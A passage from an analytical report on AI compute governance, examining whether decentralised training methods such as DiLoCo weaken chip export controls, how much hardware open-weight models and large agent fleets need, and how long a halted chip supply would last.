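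His research group used this argument in June 2026, after Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that a pause would need the compliance of every government and every firm in the computer industry, all of which would have a strong incentive to cheat. A successful pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". Better ways of checking compliance would not solve the problem. The group had once tried to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and learned that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it.

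The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) applies similar reasoning to American chip exports. Chinese companies can partly make up for scarce chips in other ways, such as with more efficient models and cheap electricity from the western provinces. The group says the debate has already moved from whether export controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

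Mueller's ecosystem looks a lot like one of Law's networks. Supporters of chip controls look for the one part of such a network that everybody needs, but Mueller emphasises how many parts it has and how many different people hold them.

Sastry and colleagues gave the usual reply, that AI chips are a tiny and specialised share of all chips. An export rule can identify them by their speed without defining AI, so it could work even if Mueller is right that nobody can separate AI from other software. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the world's stock of AI computing power at about 15.7 million H100 equivalents.

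Some of the Internet Governance Project's own evidence supports this reply. By March 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a cloud company in Malaysia on a project costing more than $2.5 billion, with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. ByteDance would be unlikely to spend that much abroad if ordinary computers could do the same work.

But the reply holds only as long as developers can't train a frontier model on ordinary computers. If they could train one on millions of gaming PCs, a government that wanted to control training would have to control gaming PCs, and Mueller would be right. Whether they can depends mostly on how much data the machines in a training run have to exchange.

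### Why training has needed one site

Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, has had to work out what a datacentre provides. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that developers divide a training run in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the groups exchange their corrections and all apply the average, so the copies stay identical. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers also divide the model itself. They may put successive layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism) or split the calculations within a layer.

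All of this creates a lot of traffic. Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same datacentre tens of gigabytes. An internet connection typically carries hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers. The difference in delay is even larger. A message takes a few millionths of a second to cross a good cluster and hundredths or tenths of a second to cross the internet.

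Also, no group can start the next step until every group has finished the current one, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta owned its cluster and could replace a faulty chip and restart from the last saved copy. If the chips belonged to volunteers who came and went every few minutes, the run would make little progress between restarts.

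Epoch AI worked out what would happen if somebody ignored all this and trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over household connections. The model has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, in steps of about 63 million tokens each. A typical household can upload about 60 megabits a second. If each correction takes 32 bits per weight, and every participant has to send one set and receive another, the traffic takes this long:

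14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000 steps

2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per step

235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Adding more computers would not shorten the 5,000 years, because that figure includes only the time the participants would spend waiting for data.

### DiLoCo and its successors

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts with the same weights, then trains on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others. At the end of this period each site works out how far its weights have moved:

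movement at one site = shared weights at the last exchange − that site's weights now

The sites average these movements, use the result to update the shared weights, and start again from there. One update rule treats the average movement as one large training correction and adds momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by a later Google team, notes that this rule gives much better models than simply adopting the average of all the new weights.

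The DiLoCo paper found that sites could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. At 500 steps, traffic falls by a factor of 500, and Epoch AI's figure falls from 5,000 years to ten. A later version also sends each number in 4 bits instead of 32, which would cut the time to about 15 months. That is still slow, but further improvements could deal with the remaining delay.

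The quality loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as training with a third less compute, so developers need 1.5 times as much compute to get a model of the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training in a single datacentre. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small experiments, and the true figure could be larger or smaller.

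Other researchers have focused on shrinking each message. Covenant AI, a company that coordinates training through a blockchain, used a method called SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each participant divides its correction into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a compressed block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. A full block would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The participant keeps a running total of what it leaves out and adds this to the next round, so a small correction that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

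The participants in Covenant-72B trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94 per cent of the time. Their connections were no faster than a good home or office line. The figure was 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model a seventh of the size from the company Prime Intellect, even though its participants exchanged results less often.

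Most of these methods still gather everyone's corrections in a common place. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each participant instead exchanges small pieces of its weights directly with several others. When bandwidth is scarce, sending fewer numbers to more neighbours produces better models. The researchers did part of this work on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, so it tests the method but does not yet show how well strangers around the world could use it.

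### Splitting the model, and training by trial and error

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Avraham and colleagues instead divided their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages and gave each participant one stage. A batch of text passes through one participant at each stage, and the corrections return by the same route. They compressed the data sent between stages by a factor of about 100 so that an internet connection could carry it. As models get wider, the computing at each stage grows faster than the traffic between stages, so this arrangement suits large models better than small ones.

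Pluralis's method also complicates the claim that capability sits in a file. Pluralis says that no participant ever holds all the weights, and it wants to develop the method until nobody can extract them from the network. Such a model would exist only as long as its participants kept running it, which is much closer to Law's idea of a network than to a file on a disk. But somebody has to choose this design, and Pluralis's own services saved copies of the model's state during the run.

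Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, is easier to spread out. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so distant computers can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the weights and send back the results. Prime Intellect post-trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way using more than 800 nodes, each a computer or group of computers. The nodes that produced attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

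The resulting model, INTELLECT-2, was less impressive than the engineering behind it. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They caution that the cause may be this kind of post-training in general rather than its distribution across sites. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster to train the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

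People can also use these methods to adapt an already trained model. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a system for further training open-weight models on consumer GPUs over the internet. In the paper's tests, the system matched or beat ordinary training without compression. Chip controls are doubly weak here because the expensive first stage has already been done in a datacentre and the further training does not need one.

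### Large companies that link their own sites

Kryś and colleagues proposed that policymakers distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute chips over the internet and no central organisation is in charge. Both use the same algorithms, but they create very different problems for regulators.

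Large companies already train models across several datacentres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. Their main reason is electricity. The largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run powered by 23 existing gas plants, with a datacentre near each plant and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre linking the datacentres. It concludes that such a run is technically feasible.

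There is some practical evidence for this. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 GPUs, first in one datacentre and then across two that were about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training across two sites was over 96 per cent as fast as training in one. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo works over much slower links. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters in four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and the model was as good as one trained in a single datacentre.

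Google also developed this method because chips in very large clusters fail constantly. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the chips into independent groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, conventional training spent 40 per cent of the cluster's time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. With 16 independent groups, the figure was 86 per cent. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips, so the results for 2.4 million depend on how realistic the simulated failures were.

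None of this makes frontier training hard to find. A company that links its own sites still builds enormous datacentres, buys its chips from the same few suppliers and connects the sites with high-capacity fibre. A regulator would have to count the linked sites together, and any rule based on a single building's computing power would need rewriting. But a law such as the European Union's AI Act, which counts the total compute behind a model, already covers a run spread across 23 sites as well as it covers one at a single site.

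### What people have trained over the internet

Decentralised training could provide stronger support for Mueller's argument, because supporters of such training want to use computing power that nobody has gathered in one place. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough estimate of the compute used in the main runs so far.

| Model | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
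|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone |

Covenant-72B was the largest such run when Lidin and colleagues reported it, and it used about a twentieth of the compute that triggers extra duties in the European Union. They compared it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it conventionally in a datacentre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Llama 2 scored 65.6. Llama 2 did better on several tests of common sense, including one on which it scored 84.3 per cent to Covenant-72B's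 80.6.

The two models differ in data and methods as well as chip location, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. It does show that any loss in performance wasn't crippling. Earlier runs had left that in doubt, because INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU and a version of Consilience scored 24.2, when guessing would get about 25. However, the datacentre model that the open group matched was more than two years old, while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months.

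The word "decentralised" can also mislead about who took part. Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, the chip that ByteDance was seeking in Malaysia. About 17 participants contributed to each round on average, so the run relied on at least 135 or so of Nvidia's advanced datacentre chips. These were spread across many places, but they were the kind of chip that export controls are meant to cover.

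Pluralis-8B comes closer to the world Mueller describes. Avraham and colleagues recruited 330 nodes, most of them consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, and trained the model in 40 days. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as a group of H100s in one place, and the model performed nearly as well as a centrally trained version. But the run used only about an eighteenth of the compute used for Covenant-72B.

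### Whether decentralised training can catch up

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while the compute used in frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

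The runs of 2026 have not kept up with that trend. Twentyfold growth from the level of late 2025 would mean a run of several times 10^24 FLOP by the end of this year. Covenant-72B, which was already in training when Epoch AI published its estimate, is less than twice the size of Consilience, and Pluralis-8B is smaller than INTELLECT-1. If frontier training has meanwhile grown fivefold again, it now uses several thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. One year and a handful of projects are too little to show that growth has slowed for good, but they are a reason to be careful with a date projected by extending two trend lines.

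Epoch AI doesn't think bandwidth will be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods for reducing traffic. With stronger compression, the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model, so this would mean 8 × 8 = 64 times as much compute. Sending data while training continues might allow another fourfold increase, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Nobody has tried all these methods together at that scale, and some may not combine well.

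Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips. It looked at two precedents. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly the number used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin has attracted about $30 billion worth of equipment by paying its participants. The same money could build an AI datacentre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations, which would have been at the frontier in 2025.

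These comparisons are generous. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's calculations were very different from AI training, so its speed isn't directly comparable. Bitcoin's machines can do almost nothing except mine bitcoin, so that comparison shows only how much equipment people will buy if they can make money from it. Decentralised AI projects do pay some participants, as Covenant AI does through its blockchain. But Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main start-ups had raised a total of about $145 million, less than it now costs to develop one leading model.

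The companies with the most chips also have little reason to join decentralised training networks. They can afford datacentres, which are more efficient, and they can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover. Epoch AI therefore expects that decentralised training will not reach frontier scale this decade, and that even if it did, the loss of quality would leave it somewhat behind. It still sees room for these networks to grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, a range wide enough to include both marginal projects and a serious source of open-weight models.

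### Where Law's account stops fitting

A conventional training run fits Law's original description of a network because it works only in a fixed arrangement. Supporters of site-based controls rely on this, since a run that can't move or lose a part is easy to inspect and stop.

Low-communication training uses software to help keep chips in step, a job that once relied on fast cables between them. With DiLoCo, the copies of the model diverge for hundreds of steps before a calculation brings them back together. The Portuguese similarly replaced an astronomer on board with a table and a set of rules. In both cases, people had thought it essential to have the expert or the next chip close by, but found it was only one way of getting the job done.

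The new networks can also keep running when members leave. Avraham and colleagues designed for participants leaving and joining every few minutes, and their run continued through 607 departures. Law's galley could not have crossed the Mediterranean with its oarsmen changing that often. Law and Mol's later idea of fluid objects, which last by changing, fits these networks better than Law's early work does. A regulator has much less to act on, because no individual participant is a chokepoint.

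The Portuguese network also had a centre in Lisbon, whereas a fully decentralised training run would have none. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer networks in which the computers coordinate directly, check each other's work and admit newcomers without anyone's permission. A government that wanted to stop such a run would have no obvious company to order to stop it and no central point at which to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues worry that the same might become true of running models.

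Full decentralisation was still an aim in 2025. No training project had achieved it, and the big runs of 2026 also had central components. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their corrections through storage from the American company Cloudflare, and a program called a validator selected which contributions to include. Pluralis used a single gatekeeper to admit newcomers and assign them to a stage. A court could order somebody to shut down any of these components. But they are mostly conveniences or defences against cheating, and researchers are looking for ways to do without them.

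Law's account still applies to the people involved. The software used to train Covenant-72B no longer depended on any particular participant, but the organisers still had to make sure there were enough of them. Participation fell for a time, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule because they had fewer contributors than planned. They paid people to stay, and kept a few more participants active than they needed so that they could quickly replace anyone who left.

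### The chips are still necessary

Decentralised training makes it less important for the chips to be together, but it does not reduce the number of chips needed and usually increases it. At 63 per cent efficiency, Pluralis needed about 1.6 times the computing capacity a datacentre would have used for the same work, and DiLoCo also loses quality as the number of sites grows. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect compute, and export controls on it, to remain important for the foreseeable future. They suggest that export rules could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers, which spreading the work across sites does not replace.

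Controls on sites are therefore likely to weaken before controls on supply. A rule that requires inspectors to visit large datacentres works only while developers still need such datacentres. A rule about who may buy advanced chips works the same way whether the buyer puts them in one building or fifty. Sites might also become harder to monitor because each cloud company sees only its own part of a training run, which is why Kryś and colleagues want providers to share more information.

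Most supply controls don't cover consumer hardware, and the size of this gap depends on how many consumer GPUs people can bring together. At the rate Pluralis achieved, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 127,000 similar nodes for 40 days. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, so volunteers have exceeded that number before. A run 1,000 times the size of Covenant-72B's, roughly the scale of Grok 4, would need about six million nodes. Both figures assume that efficiency stays the same as the network grows, which is optimistic.

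Mueller's argument is therefore much stronger for modest models than for frontier ones. To stop people from training something like Covenant-72B, a government might have to supervise a large share of the world's computing, with the harm to privacy and free expression that he describes. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralised training limits which models a government can regulate through large datacentres. Any model small enough to train over the internet may fall outside such rules, and these models will become more capable each year, even if they never match the best.

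## How much hardware a finished model needs, and what happens when new chips stop arriving

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, but the number depends on what its owner wants to do with it. Chip controls can limit the use of a copied model only if its owner needs more chips than they already have, or will need new ones to keep up with competitors or replace broken ones.

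### From parameters to chips

Chips can run a model quickly only if they hold its weights in their own memory. The minimum is therefore:

memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Anyone with a copy of a model can round each weight from the usual two bytes (16 bits) to 8 or 4 bits, a technique called quantisation. This makes the model somewhat less accurate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on a site where developers share models, puts the usual loss from 4-bit rounding at one to three points on an index where the best models that fit on a laptop score in the forties.

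In April 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which has one trillion parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum number of chips is:

at 8 bits: 10^12 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes; 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips

at 4 bits: 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes; 500 ÷ 80 = 6.25, so 7 chips

The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on, and H100s usually come in servers of eight. Local AI Master's *Kimi K2.6* (2026), a guide for people who run models themselves, also lists eight H100s as the requirement.

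Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights to produce each token. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different weights.

The largest open-weight models no longer fit on one ordinary server. Moonshot lists 2.8 trillion parameters for its next model, *Kimi K3*, and says it prepared the model during post-training to work with 4-bit weights. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. Thunder Compute, a chip rental company, puts the real figure at about 1.56 terabytes, which would take 20 H100s to hold. *AgentX*, a test of AI hardware by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Kimi K3 does not fit on a server with eight B200s (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

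The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the strictest plan in this debate, would make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Someone with 16 H100s could therefore run Kimi K2.6 without registering, even at 8 bits, but could not fit Kimi K3 into the chips' memory.

### One user and a million agents

To produce a token, a chip has to read all the active weights from its memory. For a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The laptop article gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, all active. At 4 bits per weight, the chip has to read about 40 gigabytes per token, so a laptop that reads 546 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 14 tokens a second, and in practice produces 8 to 12. But if many people use the model at once, the hardware can read the weights once and use them for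 everybody's next token. A server big enough to hold a large model for one person can therefore serve many more at little extra cost.

The memory that each user takes up eventually limits the number of users. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This cache becomes very large for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, reading files and using other software.

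Quilici and colleagues measured the effect by replaying 393 recorded coding sessions from their own firm. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, a typical request contained 88,000 tokens of earlier material and produced 413 new ones. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips handled 384 of these sessions at once, with room in memory for about 43 million tokens of stored results, or 112,000 per session. Eight B200s had room for only 22 million. A B300 has one and a half times the memory of a B200, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so most of the extra memory is available for users' sessions.

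The B200s handled 196 sessions in a comparable test. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of servers, larger groups of agents would need roughly this many chips:

| Agents working at once | B200 chips | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 410 | 210 |
| 1,000,000 | 41,000 | 21,000 |

On this basis, the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was seeking in Malaysia could run nearly 900,000 agents. The SemiAnalysis tests used about 2 megawatts for just over 1,000 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a million agents would draw 40 to 80 megawatts, less than the 100-megawatt sites that Sastry and colleagues thought were few enough to count. Supporters of chip controls are right that a million AI workers would need a datacentre, though not one of the largest.

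These figures are probably optimistic. A server running as many sessions as possible responds slowly, so a company that wanted quick replies would need more chips. An agent session may also get much more or much less done in a day than a human worker.

Older chips serve a few users much better than they serve many. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, could run DeepSeek V4 Pro for a small number of users at a cost similar to that of some newer chips. With many users, it ran short of memory and became unreasonably slow. Denying somebody the newest chips therefore limits mass use far more than small-scale use.

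Kryś and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about open release. They argue that publishing a model's weights does not spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running the model at scale still takes specialised chips that most people and organisations cannot afford. Competition for those chips is also strong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

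### How quickly the need shrinks

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming chip could match the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

The figures from 2026 suggest a similar or shorter delay. In April Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that small open-weight models answering without long reasoning matched the scores of leading reasoning models from less than a year before. Willison (2026) noted in *17th August 2026* that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. The Alibaba model has 27 billion parameters, so at 4 bits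 each it needs about 14 gigabytes of memory. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32.

Even Ahmad Osman, an optimist, expected this to take longer. At a conference in mid-2026, he predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, and he called that estimate conservative, according to a summary of his talk (AI Engineer, 2026). On this index, it took a few months at most. But the index covers only some of what people use models for. Artificial Analysis has also revised it since, so the Alibaba model's current score of 20 can't be compared with its earlier score.

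The laptop article describes something close to a natural experiment on a fixed stock of hardware. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro always had 128 gigabytes of memory, although that memory became about 50 per cent faster. Over the same period, the score of the best open-weight model that would run on it rose from 10 to 47 on one version of the Artificial Analysis index. Developers achieved this by building models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, rounding weights more aggressively, and training small models better. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, has 284 billion parameters, but a volunteer compressed it to 81 gigabytes by storing most of its weights at about 2 bits each. The scores come from the full-precision versions, so the compressed copy on a laptop is somewhat worse. It also slows down as the text gets longer.

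A smaller model saves proportionally more hardware for one user than for a company running many agents. Qwen 3.8 27B takes up about a sixtieth of the memory of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which greatly reduces the hardware needed by one person with a gaming computer. But it uses all 27 billion of its weights for every token, while DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion, so the smaller model still does more than half as much arithmetic per token. It also produces long outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives an average of 28.8 minutes and $3.53 per task, and describes the model as slow and expensive for its size. One user may be willing to wait, but a company with a million agents would save much less hardware than the difference in memory implies.

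Prices have fallen even faster than memory requirements. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 talk, puts the drop at 10-fold to 100-fold within 6 to 18 months. It also says that bills rise anyway because people want larger models, the models reason for longer, and an agent may take 20 to 100 turns on one task.

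But prices can fall without an equal fall in the number of chips needed. Some of the price drop comes from newer chips, and some may come from competition between sellers. Someone who couldn't buy more chips would benefit only from better software and smaller models.

They would also depend on other people for the smaller models. A model that needs little compute to run can need a lot to train, because developers make small models good by training them on far more data than they would otherwise use. Epoch AI found that the amount of data per active parameter in open-weight models had roughly tripled each year since 2022. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 4,500 tokens for each of its 8 billion parameters. If developers had stopped publishing new models in May 2024, the laptop in the article would still be running one that scores about 10.

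### Catching up and staying ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained what happens when training gets cheaper for everyone. They wrote a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on compute:

performance = algorithms(hardware(money))

Better hardware performs more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same number of operations. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy more performance, so those already ahead can go further (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Students could then afford to train a classifier that had previously been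 within reach only of funded laboratories, but those laboratories could still spend $1,000 on a better one.

In this account, the developers with the most compute reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before others do. Pilz and colleagues therefore thought that oversight of the largest developers could address the worst risks "at least for a time". This oversight is useful from when a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability until others can reproduce it, which they can do immediately if the developer publishes its model's weights.

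Their figures allow a rough estimate of how long the period lasts. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these make a given performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year:

2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.41 × 2.52 ≈ 3.6

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would then reach the leader's current performance in about 3.6 years. If it couldn't buy better chips and had to rely on better algorithms alone, catching up would take about 5 years. On these assumptions, withholding new chips delays followers by less than a year and a half, because they catch up mainly through better algorithms, which chip controls don't directly restrict.

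The leader would meanwhile have built better models, and whether that matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so newcomers lose almost nothing by arriving late. Some harmful uses probably have a ceiling too. Software that can break into a bank does not stop working because a rival has better software, unless the bank has used that better software to improve its defences. But in contests such as war or financial trading, a small lead can be worth a great deal, and the owner of an ageing model falls behind even though the model works as well as ever.

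### Whether better algorithms help everyone

The calculation above assumes that a better algorithm helps every developer by the same proportion. Economists often assume this too, modelling AI capability as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Under this assumption, an improvement that doubles efficiency doubles the effective compute of a developer with 100 chips and of one with 100,000.

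*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges this. It found that two of the biggest advances in language models raised efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. One was the change from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while for small developers algorithms improved at a pace much closer to that of hardware.

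If this is right, a developer with few chips gets less out of published ideas, and is also less likely to discover new ones because some improvements hardly show up in small experiments. The paper concludes that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Researchers have disagreed about how large the effect is. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that improvements that grow with scale were negligible in its data, so it left them out of its main estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumed in its main estimate that scale makes no difference, but worked out what would change if that were wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that scale matters. It also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has enough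 training compute to use them. In that case, a developer whose chip supply had stopped would eventually get no benefit from better algorithms.

The more recent work favours the view that scale matters, though it doesn't establish anything close to the extreme case. The rapid improvement of models that run on laptops is consistent with this view, because those small models came from large training runs. Running a good model takes less and less hardware, but training one may still take as much as ever.

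### Research that runs on chips

To keep up, a developer needs to run experiments as well as train models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that experiments are also harder for companies with little compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Researchers have also begun to use large amounts of compute through AI agents that write code and run experiments for them. Willison describes an OpenAI chart showing that the company's median researcher spent close to nothing on AI each day in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) puts the figure at $2,400 a day for October at list prices, or $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and one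 company may not be typical. But if AI does a growing share of AI research, a shortage of chips will also leave a laboratory with less research labour.

So far a lack of compute has held developers back less than the theory predicts. If efficiency improves 3.6 times a year, as estimated, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget should be almost two years behind. Z.ai has less than a tenth of Anthropic's budget, yet its GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The comparison is loose because the efficiency rate comes from image recognition and the budgets include the cost of serving customers. Still, the difference between the predicted and actual lag is large enough to suggest that followers have other ways to catch up, such as distillation and published research. A chip shortage would not cut off either of these, although both depend on somebody else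 staying ahead.

### How long an existing stock would last

If deliveries of new chips to an owner stopped completely, the owner could keep using the chips already installed until they broke. No current control stops deliveries completely, but this is the limiting case for all of them.

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, with its 419 interruptions in 54 days, gives an upper bound on how fast that would happen. If every interruption had been one of the 16,384 H100s dying for good, the yearly loss would have been:

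(419 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 17 per cent

The true loss must have been lower, because software errors and bad cables also interrupt training, and a restart or repair fixes many chip faults. The next table shows how much of a stock of chips would remain if all, half or a quarter of those interruptions had been permanent losses. It assumes that the loss rate stays constant as the chips age, that chips fail independently, and that the owner can still get power, cooling and ordinary parts such as fans and cables.

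| Interruptions that were dead chips | Lost each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 57% | 39% | 3.7 years |
| Half | 9% | 76% | 64% | 7.7 years |
| A quarter | 4% | 88% | 80% | 16 years |

The assumption of a constant failure rate is the weakest of these, because electronic equipment often fails more as it ages. The sixteen-year figure is a long extrapolation from a 54-day run. An owner could also do better than the table by running chips less hard or by repairing broken servers with parts from others.

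The rate in Google's work on Decoupled DiLoCo is even higher, at one failure per chip per year, but it is a poor guide to how quickly chips wear out. If every such failure were permanent, nearly two-thirds of a datacentre's chips would be dead within a year, far more than owners see. Training is affected by how often a run stops, whether the failed chip needs restarting or replacing.

The age at which companies normally retire chips is also a poor guide, because they often replace working chips with much better new ones. Quilici and colleagues found that B300s gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as H100s on one of Alibaba's models. A company that can't buy B300s doesn't have this reason to replace its H100s and will keep them until they fail.

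As a stock of chips wore out, it would also become unreliable for training new models much sooner than for running existing ones. One broken chip can hold up a whole conventional training run, whereas a chip that fails in a datacentre serving users takes down only one server or a small group of them.

In a competition, growth elsewhere would hurt the owner far more than broken chips would. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, because new chips have more memory and better connections as well as more speed. If an owner with 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity gets no new chips and the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the owner's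 share falls to about 0.6 per cent after three years, even if no chips break. Losing 9 per cent of the chips each year would reduce it to about 0.4 per cent.

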